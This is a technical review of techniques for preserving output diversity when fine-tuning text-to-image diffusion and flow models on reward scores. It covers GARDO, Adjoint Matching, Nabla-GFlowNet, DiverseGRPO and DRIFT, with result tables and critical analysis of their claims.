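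He and colleagues say this amplifies the reward for good, unusual images, but $d_i$ is usually well below 1, so the formula as written shrinks every positive advantage. Advantages in a group originally add up to zero, but after the change their sum is negative, and the update mostly pushes the model away from poor images instead of towards good ones. This might slow collapse even if $d_i$ were the same for every image. A run with all positive advantages multiplied by a constant would show how much of the benefit comes from favouring unusual images.

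During training, all images in a group also start from the same noise, so they differ only because of the noise the sampler adds later. The term therefore encourages variety from this added noise, whereas users mostly get variety from different starting noise.

### GARDO's results

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 2,000 steps with GenEval as the reward. They measured the other scores on 200 prompts with four images each. Diversity is the average cosine distance between DINOv3 embeddings of images from the same prompt, apparently multiplied by 100.

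| Model | GenEval | HPSv3 | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| GRPO | 0.95 | 6.73 | 28.4 | 15.6 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 6.91 | 28.5 | 15.9 |
| The same, with a KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 0.81 | 10.17 | 28.7 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.95 | 8.61 | 28.6 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 29.4 | 25.0 |

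Leaving out the division by the standard deviation helps only a little here.

The ordinary KL penalty does much better here than in Liu and colleagues' experiment, where it barely beat mixing in images from the base model. A mixture of 58% images from the unpenalised model in the row above and 42% from the base model would match the penalised model's GenEval score of 0.81. Its HPSv3 score would be only 8.08, far below the penalised model's 10.17, so the penalty did more than slow the training down. The mixture's diversity would be at least 18.4, compared with 21.7 for the penalised model, though the formula gives only a lower limit.

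GARDO reaches a much higher GenEval score than the penalised model in the same number of steps. Even without the diversity term, it keeps far more variety than GRPO at the same score. But its HPSv3 score is below the base model's, and its PickScore is slightly below (22.34 versus 22.40). If a GenEval score of 0.81 is enough, the ordinary penalty gives better preference scores. GARDO raises the aesthetic and ImageReward scores above the base model's, but these aren't fully held out because GARDO uses them to choose which images to penalise.

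The diversity score of 25.0, higher than the base model's, also calls for caution because GARDO trains on distances between DINOv3 embeddings and the evaluation uses the same embeddings. The diversity term raised HPSv3 and CLIPScore as well, so the gain probably doesn't come from random damage to the images, but a DreamSim score would be better evidence.

When the reward is text rendering, the model scores higher the fewer letters it gets wrong. The results after 600 steps follow a similar pattern.

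| Model | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty (β = 0.01), without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.9 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

GARDO's diversity gain didn't carry over to DiffusionNFT. There, GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval with a diversity of 14.6, only two thirds of the base model's. That was still higher than the 11.8 DiffusionNFT reached without a penalty, but the difference between the two experiments suggests that GARDO's effect on diversity depends heavily on the training algorithm.

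### Which denoising steps to train

Another way to limit departure from the base model is to train only some of the denoising steps, though researchers disagree about which ones. Neupane and colleagues report that Barceló and colleagues (2024) refine the middle steps, where the content of the image takes shape, while B2-DiffuRL (2025) concentrates on the late steps, because the final reward is a more reliable training signal for those steps.

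SGPO, a method from Yan and colleagues, applies the preference reward only to the middle steps. It rewards the early steps for moving away from the starting noise and the late steps for staying close to the base model's output. They argue that an early, noisy image has little connection to the final reward, and that training on the late steps mostly exaggerates details.

Neupane and colleagues argue for training only a few early steps at first, and support this with two propositions. Their method, iADD, starts with 5 of the 20 steps and expands to 10, 15 and finally all 20.

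The first concerns how far training can move the final image. If training changes the predicted noise at step $t$ by $\delta\epsilon_t$, the final image changes by approximately

$$\delta x_0=\sum_{t\in S}J_{t-1\to0}\,b_t\,\delta\epsilon_t$$

where $S$ is the set of trained steps, $b_t$ is a coefficient of the sampler, and $J_{t-1\to0}$ describes how a change at that point carries through to the final image. Neupane and colleagues argue that $b_t$ and $J$ are larger at early steps, so training steps spread over the whole process moves the image further than training the same number of late steps.

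This is plausible, but the proof adds up the sizes of the changes, and changes in opposite directions can cancel. It also treats $\delta\epsilon_t$ as similar in size at every step, although training may change some steps much more than others. Most importantly, moving images further doesn't make them more varied, since early steps could move every image to the same layout. Neupane and colleagues reply that a model with less control has to simplify its images to satisfy the reward, but they don't prove this.

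Their other proposition says that training fewer steps preserves more volume. Picture a small cloud of starting noise passing through the sampler. If the cloud shrinks, similar starting points lead to more similar images. The logarithm of the change in volume is a sum over steps:

$$\ln|\det J_{T\to0}|=\sum_{t\in S}\ln|\det J_t^{\text{tuned}}|+\sum_{t\notin S}\ln|\det J_t^{\text{base}}|$$

If every trained step shrinks the cloud of samples more than its base version does, training fewer steps must shrink it less, but that assumption is most of what needs proving.

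The formula also idealises the training in ways that matter:

- It leaves the untrained steps exactly as they were. In iADD, however, all steps share the same LoRA weights, so training one step changes the others too.
- It assumes that a trained step shrinks the cloud by the same amount however many steps are trained. To reach the same reward, five steps may each have to change more than twenty would.
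- It describes a sampler that adds no noise, whereas iADD's experiments use one that does.

A map can preserve volume and still reduce the variety people see. If it squeezes one direction to a tenth and stretches another tenfold, the volume stays the same, but people might notice differences only along the squeezed direction.

Neupane and colleagues acknowledge that the propositions are idealised and test their predictions on trained models. The logarithm of the cloud's volume was −25,963 with sparse updates and −27,568 when they trained every step, a difference of 1,605, or 3.7 standard errors, across 24 pairs of prompts and seeds. Stable Diffusion's compressed images have 16,384 dimensions at the usual image size, so the cloud was about 10% wider per dimension on average with sparse updates. But they matched the two runs on compute rather than reward, so the sparse run may have moved less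 far from the base model.

They do compare Inception Scores at roughly equal reward. DDPO trained on five steps from anywhere in the sampling process scored higher than DDPO trained on all twenty. With a branching sampler, training on a few steps from anywhere also scored higher than training on the same number of late steps. Neither test includes a run trained only on early steps, so the results are better evidence for training on few steps than for training on early ones. The late-only run may not fully represent B2-DiffuRL, since Neupane and colleagues also call that method "backward-progressive", which suggests that it extends to earlier steps as training continues.

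Their Inception Score is a weak measure of diversity collapse because it pools images from all the prompts. It also uses CLIP embeddings in place of a classifier, and the training reward, CLIPScore, relies on CLIP too. The LPIPS results are more useful because they compare images generated from the same prompt. Combining iADD with GRPO gave a slightly higher LPIPS distance than DanceGRPO (0.778 versus 0.762) and a higher CLIPScore (0.413 versus 0.389).

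The choice of steps may not explain iADD's results. While generating each training image, iADD also splits it into four partly finished versions, then periodically drops the less promising ones and copies the better ones. This selection is mild, since a version whose predicted CLIPScore is 0.1 higher gets about 22% more weight. Adding a KL penalty to the full method made almost no difference, with a CLIPScore of 0.380 and an Inception Score of 1.300, compared with 0.383 and 1.304 without it.

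Yan and colleagues got a different result for B2-DiffuRL. At an aesthetic score near 6.0, its LPIPS distance was 0.647, well above DDPO's 0.601 and close to SGPO's 0.653. A method that favours late steps can therefore keep its LPIPS diversity, at least with that reward. In a separate test with PickScore as the reward, SGPO's Inception Score was 22.6 when they trained only the middle steps and 23.5 when they added the early-step reward. This suggests that early steps are worth training, but perhaps on a different objective from the final reward.

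Trying iADD's schedule on its own takes little compute. Neupane and colleagues' DDPO run took 2.55 GPU hours to reach a CLIPScore of 0.388, and 2.46 hours when it trained on the growing set of steps. The full method took 7.43 hours, mostly because it also generates and scores partly finished images. If you test the schedule on your own model, it's worth adding runs that train only the first five and only the last five steps, and comparing their DreamSim diversity at the same reward.

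## Training toward a reward-weighted distribution

With a KL penalty, the best possible model samples from the reward-weighted distribution, which still includes every kind of image the base model produces. Several methods explicitly target this distribution and use it to calculate how far the model should move at each denoising step.

### Why a KL-penalised policy gradient can miss the target

GRPO with a KL penalty has the same target in principle, but in practice it rarely restores a type of image that the model has almost stopped generating. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) describes another error, which would remain even with unlimited samples and training time. The starting noise always comes from the same Gaussian distribution, so training can't make the noise that leads to good images more common.

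Suppose there are two equally common kinds of starting noise. The base model turns the first kind into a photograph 90% of the time and a painting 10% of the time, and the second kind the other way round. Paintings score 1, photographs score 0, and $\beta=0.5$. The reward-weighted distribution multiplies the odds of a painting by $e^2\approx7.4$, which gives 88% paintings. But the penalised objective applies this factor to each kind of noise separately:

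$$\frac{0.1\cdot7.4}{0.9+0.1\cdot7.4}\approx0.45,\qquad \frac{0.9\cdot7.4}{0.1+0.9\cdot7.4}\approx0.99$$

The average is 72% paintings, which the formula would give at $\beta\approx1.07$, as if the penalty were twice as strong. In this example the error preserves variety and lowers the reward. Correcting it gives $\beta$ the effect that the formula predicts, but does not in itself keep a model varied. If the sampler adds no noise, each starting point leads to exactly one image, and the penalised optimum is the base model.

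### Nabla-GFlowNet

Liu, Xiao and colleagues start from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to build objects step by step so that each object appears in proportion to a given weight. Give every partly denoised picture $x_t$ a flow $F(x_t)$, the amount of probability that passes through it. The flow of a finished image is its weight. The flows balance if, for every step,

$$F(x_t)\,p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)=F(x_{t-1})\,q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})$$

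where $q$ is the fixed process that adds noise to images.

For example, suppose two finished images have weights 6 and 2, and there are two half-finished pictures, $s$ and $s'$. Noising turns the first image into $s$ or $s'$ with equal probability, and always turns the second into $s$. The flow through $s$ is 3 + 2 = 5, and the flow through $s'$ is 3. To satisfy the balance, the sampler must visit $s$ 5/8 of the time and finish it as the first image 3/5 of the time. The first image then appears 5/8 × 3/5 + 3/8 = 6/8 of the time, which matches its share of the total weight. An image that appears too often violates the balance just as much as one that appears too rarely.

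This condition gives only one equation per step. Nabla-GFlowNet takes logarithms and differentiates with respect to $x_{t-1}$, which gives an equation for every coordinate of the picture and lets training use the reward's gradient. If the weights came from the reward alone, though, the model could forget what natural images look like. Liu, Xiao and colleagues therefore write the same equation for the base model and subtract it. Both models share the noising process, so that term cancels:

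$$\nabla\ln\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\text{base}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}=\nabla\ln\tilde F(x_{t-1}),\qquad \nabla\ln\tilde F(x_0)=\lambda\,\nabla r(x_0)$$

Here $\tilde F$ is the ratio of the two models' flows, and $\lambda=1/\beta$ is the weight on the reward. (They call this weight a temperature and write it as $\beta$, so a higher temperature in their paper means a stronger reward.)

For Gaussian steps, the left side is $(\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{base}})/\sigma_t^2$. The equation therefore specifies how far to shift each step from the base model's prediction, and the loss is the squared error in that shift. Without a penalty, DRaFT has no such target and keeps changing the model as long as the reward has a gradient.

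The flow ratio for half-finished images is unknown, so Liu, Xiao and colleagues approximate its gradient by predicting the finished image in one step and computing the reward gradient at that prediction. They weaken this gradient at noisy steps and add a correction from a second network.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was fine-tuned for 200 updates with each method, and the checkpoint with the highest reward was evaluated. Diversity was measured as the variance of DreamSim embeddings. DRaFT-1 backpropagates through only the last step, and DRaFT-LV is a lower-variance version of it. DAG-DB uses the balance condition without gradients or a base-model correction.

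| Model | Aesthetic reward | Diversity | FID | HPSv2 reward | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.83 | 0.359 | 216 | 0.238 | 0.378 | 563 |
| DDPO | 6.68 | 0.330 | 312 | 0.252 | – | 681 |
| DAG-DB | 7.73 | 0.159 | 595 | 0.252 | 0.325 | 866 |
| ReFL | 9.53 | 0.082 | 1,765 | 0.367 | 0.198 | 1,191 |
| DRaFT-1 | 10.16 | 0.042 | 1,665 | 0.370 | 0.190 | 1,222 |
| DRaFT-LV | 10.21 | 0.064 | 1,854 | 0.375 | 0.211 | 1,164 |
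| Nabla-GFlowNet | 7.90 | 0.297 | 317 | 0.353 | 0.244 | 1,000 |

(The paper lists DDPO's HPSv2 diversity as 0.035, which is probably a misprint, since the reward had barely moved.)

In the aesthetic experiments, Nabla-GFlowNet reached a higher reward than DAG-DB, with nearly twice the diversity. ReFL and DRaFT reached much higher rewards, so comparing final checkpoints with theirs isn't fair. But Liu, Xiao and colleagues also plotted checkpoints every five updates and found that Nabla-GFlowNet had a better trade-off between reward and diversity.

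The HPSv2 results are less convincing. A mixture of 84% DRaFT-LV images and 16% base-model images would match Nabla-GFlowNet's reward of 0.353 and have a diversity of at least 0.238, probably more, so Nabla-GFlowNet's 0.244 is no clear improvement. With ImageReward as the reward, Nabla-GFlowNet beat DRaFT on both reward and diversity, but DRaFT also gained less reward than DAG-DB, so DRaFT's settings probably didn't suit ImageReward.

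Later tests were less favourable. Reward Score Matching, by Lee, Chang and colleagues, found that the correction network's output was negligible compared with the reward gradient. Removing the network saved time without worsening the trade-off between reward and diversity. A second loss, from differentiating the balance condition with respect to $x_t$, made training unstable when given substantial weight. This loss already seemed to matter little in the original results, where leaving it out changed the aesthetic reward only from 7.90 to 7.86 and diversity from 0.297 to 0.292.

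In the theory, the correction network was supposed to make the approximate target exact. A very noisy picture might still become either a dog or a cat, and a one-step prediction blends the two. The reward gradient of that blend is a poor guide to either animal. Lee, Chang and colleagues report that the original method's performance dropped sharply when they trained it on HPSv2.1 with GenEval's prompts, which require the model to learn at these noisy steps. The animal prompts in the early experiments hardly tested whether the model could learn at those steps.

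### Adjoint Matching

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues treat fine-tuning as a problem of steering. The base model's sampler already carries noise towards an image, with random disturbances along the way. Fine-tuning adds a steering term $u$, which has a cost, and the aim is to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\int\tfrac12\|u\|^2\,dt-\lambda\,r(x_0)\Big]$$

The average steering cost equals the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and base models' denoising paths from the same starting noise. For finished images $x_0$ and starting noise $x_T$, the best possible steering gives

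$$p^*(x_T,x_0)=p_{\text{base}}(x_T,x_0)\;\frac{e^{\lambda r(x_0)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\lambda r(x_0)}\mid x_T\big]}$$

The denominator causes the error in the example with two kinds of noise. It is larger for noise that leads to good images, so it cancels the extra weight that this noise should have received.

If the finished image doesn't depend on the starting noise, the denominator is the same for every $x_T$ and has no effect. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues achieve this by adding enough random noise during sampling to erase all trace of the starting point. For a standard flow model, with $s$ running from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, this memoryless schedule is

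$$\sigma(s)^2=\frac{2(1-s)}{s}$$

It is 18 at $s=0.1$, 2 at $s=0.5$ and 0.22 at $s=0.9$. In the earlier example, each kind of noise would then lead to a painting half the time in the base model and 88% of the time after fine-tuning. Only training needs the extra noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a model fine-tuned this way can use a sampler that adds no noise and still draw from the same distribution.

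The result also applies to other methods. DDPM, the diffusion sampler that Liu, Xiao and colleagues used for Nabla-GFlowNet, is already memoryless. According to the formulas in Lee, Chang and colleagues' paper, Flow-GRPO's noise level is $a\sqrt{(1-s)/s}$, which matches the memoryless schedule when $a=\sqrt2$. DanceGRPO's noise level is constant, so it can't match that schedule.

Adjoint Matching then trains the flow model in three steps:

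1. Generate images with the memoryless schedule and save the noisy pictures along each path.
2. Compute the gradient of $\lambda r$ at the finished image and carry it back along the path through the base model. This gives a vector $b_t$ at each step, the direction in which changing the noisy picture would raise the final reward.
3. Train the network so that its velocity differs from the base model's by $\sigma_t^2 b_t/2$.

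The loss is a regression:

$$L=\sum_t\Big\|\frac{2}{\sigma_t}\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{base}})-\sigma_t\,b_t\Big\|^2$$

Carrying the gradient back through the base model instead of the fine-tuned one drops terms that average to zero at the optimum, so the calculation is less noisy and takes less computation. It is still computationally demanding. Joonseok Lee, Jaewoong Choi, Jaemoo Choi and their co-authors (2026) point to the computation needed to simulate complete noisy paths, and the backward pass needs another calculation through the network at every step.

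Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned their own text-to-image flow model on ImageReward, so all the scores below are held out. DRaFT-40 backpropagates through all 40 sampling steps. The images come from a sampler that adds no noise, and the results are averages over three training runs.

| Model | CLIPScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | DreamSim diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
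| ReFL | 30.1 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.1 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.4 | 19.6 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 2,500 | 31.6 | 19.7 | 24.1 | 39.9 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.7 | 19.8 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

Adjoint Matching with $\lambda=12{,}500$ keeps 66% of the base model's diversity, while DRaFT-1 keeps 48% at practically the same HPSv2 score. Adjoint Matching also has higher CLIPScore and PickScore, so its variety doesn't seem to come from ignoring the prompt. With $\lambda=2{,}500$, it matches DRaFT-40's HPSv2 score and has a clearly higher CLIPScore, but its lead in diversity is much smaller, at about 1.4 standard errors. Part of DRaFT-1's loss of variety may therefore come from training only the last step.

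Other groups' results are mixed. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) fine-tunes FLUX.2-Klein, a flow model with 4 billion parameters, on HPSv2. DRaFT and ReFL gain slightly more on some fidelity metrics, while the adjoint versions keep much more variety within each prompt, measured by LPIPS. The adjoint versions use a sampler without noise and a different penalty, so the argument about memoryless noise doesn't cover them.

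*Gradual Fine-Tuning for Flow Matching Models* (2026) reports that, on a two-dimensional toy problem whose target had two separate clusters, Adjoint Matching put all its samples in one tight group. The comparison is uneven because the two methods that succeeded learned from samples of the target, whereas Adjoint Matching had only a reward. Even so, a proof about the optimum doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

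### Reward Score Matching

Lee, Chang and colleagues show that these methods, along with ReFL, DRaFT and GRPO, can use nearly the same loss. The score $s$ of a noisy picture is the direction in which it becomes more probable. Fine-tuning trains the model's score to match the base model's score plus a push towards higher reward:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\big[C_t\,\|s_\theta-(s_{\text{base}}+\gamma_t\,g_t)\|^2\big]$$

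Here $g_t$ is an estimate of the ideal push, $\gamma_t$ adjusts its strength and $C_t$ sets how much each step counts. Some methods add a term that keeps the model close to its previous version. The methods differ mainly in how they estimate $g_t$.

| Method | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|
| ReFL | Reward gradient at a one-step prediction of the finished image |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | The same, but after one more denoising step |
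| DRaFT-K | Reward gradient at the finished image, for the last K steps only |
| Adjoint Matching | Reward gradient at the finished image, carried back through every step |
| DDPO and GRPO | The finished image's reward times the random noise added at that step |

Estimates from one-step predictions vary little but are badly biased when the image is very noisy. Multiplying the reward by the added noise gives the right direction on average, but it takes many samples, especially at late steps. Lee, Chang and colleagues found in a toy problem with a known answer that a biased estimate could still be more accurate than an unbiased one when compute was limited.

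Methods that share this form can still have different targets. DRaFT fits the formula only with an added KL penalty, which its usual version lacks. The strength $\gamma_t$ also affects the result. In Adjoint Matching, this strength is exactly right only with the memoryless schedule; at half that noise level, it falls to 40% of the correct value.

Lee, Chang and colleagues modified Nabla-GFlowNet and VGG-Flow, a related method for flow models from *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (2025). They took the reward gradient at the actual finished image and applied it directly to earlier steps, without carrying it back through the sampler. They also gave noisy steps more weight. Both methods then gained reward much faster. However, applying the gradient directly is an approximation, so the faster versions aren't guaranteed to reach the reward-weighted distribution either.

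For GRPO-style methods, the redesign draws more samples at the steps where they help most. With GenEval as the reward, it puts all the branching in the first four steps, when the objects and their layout take shape. The resulting model reached a GenEval score of 0.97, and its CLIPScore rose from 0.289 to 0.316. Its PickScore fell from 22.67 to 22.28, which fits the pattern of correct objects in plainer scenes.

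Lee, Chang and colleagues also plotted HPSv2.1 reward against DreamSim diversity for three redesigns, and none did worse than the method it started from. The extra speed therefore doesn't seem to reduce variety at a given reward. But each plot compares a redesign only with its own baseline, and the base models and prompts differ between plots, so the plots can't show which approach keeps the most variety. None includes Adjoint Matching. The horizontal axis is also the training reward, and Lee, Chang and colleagues say their redesigns do not eliminate reward hacking.

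### Heavy weights and faulty rewards

The reward weights in these experiments are very large. Adjoint Matching used $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 12,500, and Nabla-GFlowNet used 5,000 to 10,000 for the aesthetic score and 500,000 for HPSv2. At $\lambda=1{,}000$, scoring 0.01 higher on ImageReward multiplies an image's odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A model that matched this target exactly would produce little besides the highest-scoring kind of image for each prompt.

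The trained models were far more varied than that, so much of their variety probably survived because training stopped well short of the target. Adjoint Matching's own results also suggest this, since raising $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 12,500 reduced diversity only from 43.1 to 37.2. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues present $\lambda$ as a more principled control than early stopping, but a longer run at the same $\lambda$ might lose much more variety. You still need a reward–diversity curve, and it's worth trying much smaller weights. *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning* describes a method that needs neither reward gradients nor multipliers like $\lambda$, and reports competitive results on Stable Diffusion.

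Sampling exactly from the target distribution doesn't correct a faulty reward either. Suppose the reward model gives higher scores to images with a defect that appears in one of every million base-model images. Defective images become as common as clean ones once $\lambda$ times their score advantage reaches $\ln(10^6)\approx13.8$. That takes an advantage of 1.4 points at $\lambda=10$ but only 0.014 at $\lambda=1{,}000$.

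## Adding a diversity term to the reward

A KL penalty preserves variety by keeping the model close to the base model. You can also reward variety directly, but variety is a property of a set of images, and reinforcement learning needs a score for each image.

### From a set's diversity to one image's bonus

A common solution is to give each image a bonus equal to its average distance from the other images of its prompt. Let $D$ be the average distance between two of the model's images, and $d_i$ the average distance from image $i$ to the rest. If copies of image $i$ replace a small share $\varepsilon$ of the model's output, about $2\varepsilon$ of all pairs now include a copy, and those pairs are $d_i$ apart on average instead of $D$. Diversity therefore changes by about

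$$2\varepsilon\,(d_i-D)$$

Making an image more common raises diversity if it is further from the others than average, so the bonus rewards images that increase diversity. Passaro and colleagues use the same kind of derivative to turn other properties of a set into rewards for single images.

To see how such a bonus can prevent collapse, it helps to know how collapse happens without one. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, divide a prompt's images into kinds and write $w_k$ for the share of kind $k$, $\bar r_k$ for its average reward and $\bar r$ for the average over all images. Training then changes the shares according to

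$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\,(\bar r_k-\bar r)$$

During reward fine-tuning, any kind of image that scores below average becomes less common, which raises the average, until only the highest-scoring kind remains. A bonus for distance between images counteracts this because a kind's reward rises as it becomes rarer.

In the wolf example, the reward is 0 for photographs, 0.5 for watercolours and 1 for fantasy paintings. Suppose that two images of different kinds are 1 apart and two of the same kind are 0 apart. With no diversity bonus and no KL penalty, the model ends up drawing only fantasy paintings. If each image's average distance to the others is added to its reward, the shares settle at 75% fantasy paintings and 25% watercolours. The total reward is then 1 + 0.25 for a fantasy painting and 0.5 + 0.75 for a watercolour, both 1.25. A photograph's total would be at most 0 + 1, so photographs still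 disappear. Doubling the bonus raises their share to 8%.

The bonus can only reward variety that appears in the group. If a group of eight images consists of two sets of four duplicates, every image has the same average distance to the others, so all eight get the same bonus.

It can also reward damaged images, since random artefacts increase distances. One of Passaro and colleagues' rewards reduces this risk. It is based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and works out as

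$$\text{average distance to the model's own images}\;-\;\text{average distance to the base model's images}$$

An image of a malformed wolf is far from both sets, so the two terms largely cancel. A well-formed watercolour that the base model draws often but the fine-tuned model rarely draws still gets a bonus.

Another version rewards DreamSim diversity. When trained to render text correctly, it reached an accuracy of 0.96 with 17% more diversity than a run with an ordinary penalty, and training took only 1% longer.

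### Scoring many images at once

The idea of rewarding a whole distribution is older than these bonuses. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, used it to make Stable Diffusion 2 draw people with a wider range of skin tones. For each prompt, the model generated 16 images, and a classifier sorted them into four skin-tone categories. If $p_a$ is the share of images in category $a$, the reward was

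$$-\sqrt{\sum_{a=1}^{4}\left(p_a-\tfrac14\right)^2}$$

This is zero when each category has four images and −0.87 when all 16 are in the same one.

All 16 images in a set receive the same score, so the update treats them alike even if 14 show light-skinned people and two show dark-skinned people. Sets with more dark-skinned people score higher, so the rarer tones still become more common over many sets. But each image's reward is noisy because it also depends on the other 15 images.

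On portraits of people in 100 occupations, the distance from an even split fell from 0.556 to 0.453. If one tone dominates and the other three share the rest equally, this means the dominant tone's share fell from 73% to 64%, which is a real improvement but still far from the 25% of an even split.

The same experiments show why a diversity reward needs to be combined with others.

| Training reward | ImageReward score | Distance from an even split |
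|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.273 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward | 0.783 | 0.659 |
| Skin-tone diversity | 0.093 | 0.479 |
| Both, plus an object-detection reward | 0.701 | 0.499 |

Training on ImageReward alone made skin tones less varied, although that reward has nothing to do with skin tone. Training on diversity alone made the images less attractive or less faithful to their prompts. Training on both rewards together gave most of the benefit of each.

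This reward counts only skin tone, so sixteen near-identical portraits with four of each tone would get a perfect score. A broader alternative is to compare the model's images with real photographs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, use the FID between the two as a reward. A standard FID needs about 50,000 images, far too many for each update, so they estimate the effect of a few images at a time:

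1. Generate a reference set of 5,000 images.
2. Replace 50 of them with new images of the same classes.
3. Compute the FID between the updated set and real photographs, and give its negative to the 50 new images as their reward.
4. Repeat with other replacements, and train on the ones that score best.
5. Generate a new reference set every 10 training steps.

Differences in FID between replacements come almost entirely from the new images. Computing the FID takes only 8% of each training step.

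Li and colleagues tested this on SiT, a model that generates images of 1,000 fixed object classes. After 450 steps, its FID fell from 8.30 to 5.77. Training on ImageReward instead raised it to 34.26. Since FID was also the reward, other measures are more informative. The same distance computed with DINOv2 features fell from 230 to 165, so the improvement isn't specific to the Inception features that FID uses. But recall fell slightly, from 0.753 to 0.726, which suggests that the model didn't cover more kinds of real image than before. When they switched to a sampler that adds no noise, FID barely improved with training.

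The method has no obvious equivalent for text prompts, because few prompts have thousands of matching photographs. The experiments also didn't combine FID with a preference score, so they don't show whether FID could offset the collapse that such a score causes.

### DiverseGRPO: a bonus for rare groups

DiverseGRPO sorts images into groups and pays more for images in small ones. It computes the DreamSim distance $d_{ij}$ between every two images of a prompt and turns it into a similarity:

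$$A_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Spectral clustering then treats the images as a network in which similar images have strong links. It divides each link by the square root of the product of the two images' total link strengths, and computes eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. If the network consisted of three groups with no links between them, three eigenvectors would be enough to tell the groups apart, and each image's entries in them would depend almost entirely on its group. Real groups have weak links between them, so the entries only cluster together, and k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, finds the clusters. (The paper says to use the smallest eigenvalues, but for this matrix the largest ones identify the groups.)

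With $N$ images for the prompt and $n_k$ in image $i$'s cluster, the bonus is

$$E_i=\sqrt{N/n_k}$$

If 16 images of wolves fall into clusters of 12, 3 and 1, the bonuses are 1.15, 2.31 and 4. Unlike an average distance, this bonus doesn't increase as an image becomes more extreme, so a melted wolf gets no more than a well-formed one in a cluster of the same size. But the algorithm divides the images even if all 16 look practically the same, and those in the smallest cluster then get the largest bonus for trivial differences.

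DiverseGRPO adds 0.7 times the diversity bonus to the reward. In the runs trained on PickScore, DiverseGRPO and Flow-GRPO differ by only about 0.003 in average score, so a bonus of this size would overwhelm the reward unless the scores were rescaled first. Anyone reimplementing the method should check whether they were.

The other part of DiverseGRPO is a penalty on early denoising steps. Liu, Huang and colleagues generated images that shared their first few steps and then diverged. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. The usual KL penalty divides by the noise variance, so it is weakest at exactly these steps. They replace it with

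$$\tfrac12\,\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{base}}\|^2$$

for the first four steps and nothing afterwards. Four steps are a large part of the process here, because training uses only ten steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and six for FLUX. The approach is nearly the reverse of iADD's, which begins by training only early steps.

These are the results against Flow-GRPO. FID compares each model with its base model.

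| Base model, reward | Method | DreamSim diversity | FID | CLIPScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 0.128 | 56.2 | 0.328 | 1.365 |
| | DiverseGRPO | 0.152 | 43.1 | 0.334 | 1.401 |
| FLUX.1-dev, PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 0.138 | 68.7 | 0.320 | 1.350 |
| | DiverseGRPO | 0.158 | 62.5 | 0.327 | 1.396 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, HPSv3 | Flow-GRPO | 0.163 | 34.0 | 0.331 | 1.304 |
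| | DiverseGRPO | 0.185 | 29.8 | 0.334 | 1.324 |

Diversity rises by 14% to 19%, and PickScore is slightly higher in all three settings. The held-out metrics CLIPScore and ImageReward also rise, so the extra variety doesn't seem to come from ignoring the prompt.

However, the baseline has no KL penalty, which Liu, Huang and colleagues left out because it slows the gain in reward. Since DiverseGRPO includes its own penalty, a fair test would also compare it with a baseline that has an ordinary KL penalty, at the same reward. In their ablation, the early-step penalty alone increased diversity and adding the bonus increased it further, so both parts seem to help.

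### DRIFT: sampling, prompt noise and a clipped bonus

DRIFT, from Liu and colleagues, changes GRPO in three places.

It first generates twice as many images as it needs and keeps the half that are most alike. With groups of eight, it generates 16 candidates for each prompt. For every candidate, it adds up the DreamSim distances to the seven nearest others, then keeps the candidate with the smallest total, along with those seven neighbours.

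Discarding the most unusual images is a surprising way to preserve variety. Liu and colleagues argue that large reward differences within a group make the model's distribution too narrow, and that similar images have more similar rewards. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a group with small differences produces advantages of the same size as a group with large ones. Another explanation is that the images left in each group are mostly of one kind. If the update compares photographs with photographs, it has less effect on the balance between photographs and watercolours. That would fit the results, though Liu and colleagues don't test it.

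Selection did better than training on more images when Liu and colleagues compared it with a run that generated the same 16 candidates and trained on all of them.

| | DreamSim diversity | CLIP diversity | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 images | 0.468 | 0.129 | 0.364 | 0.536 |
| The 8 most similar | 0.582 | 0.168 | 0.397 | 0.730 |

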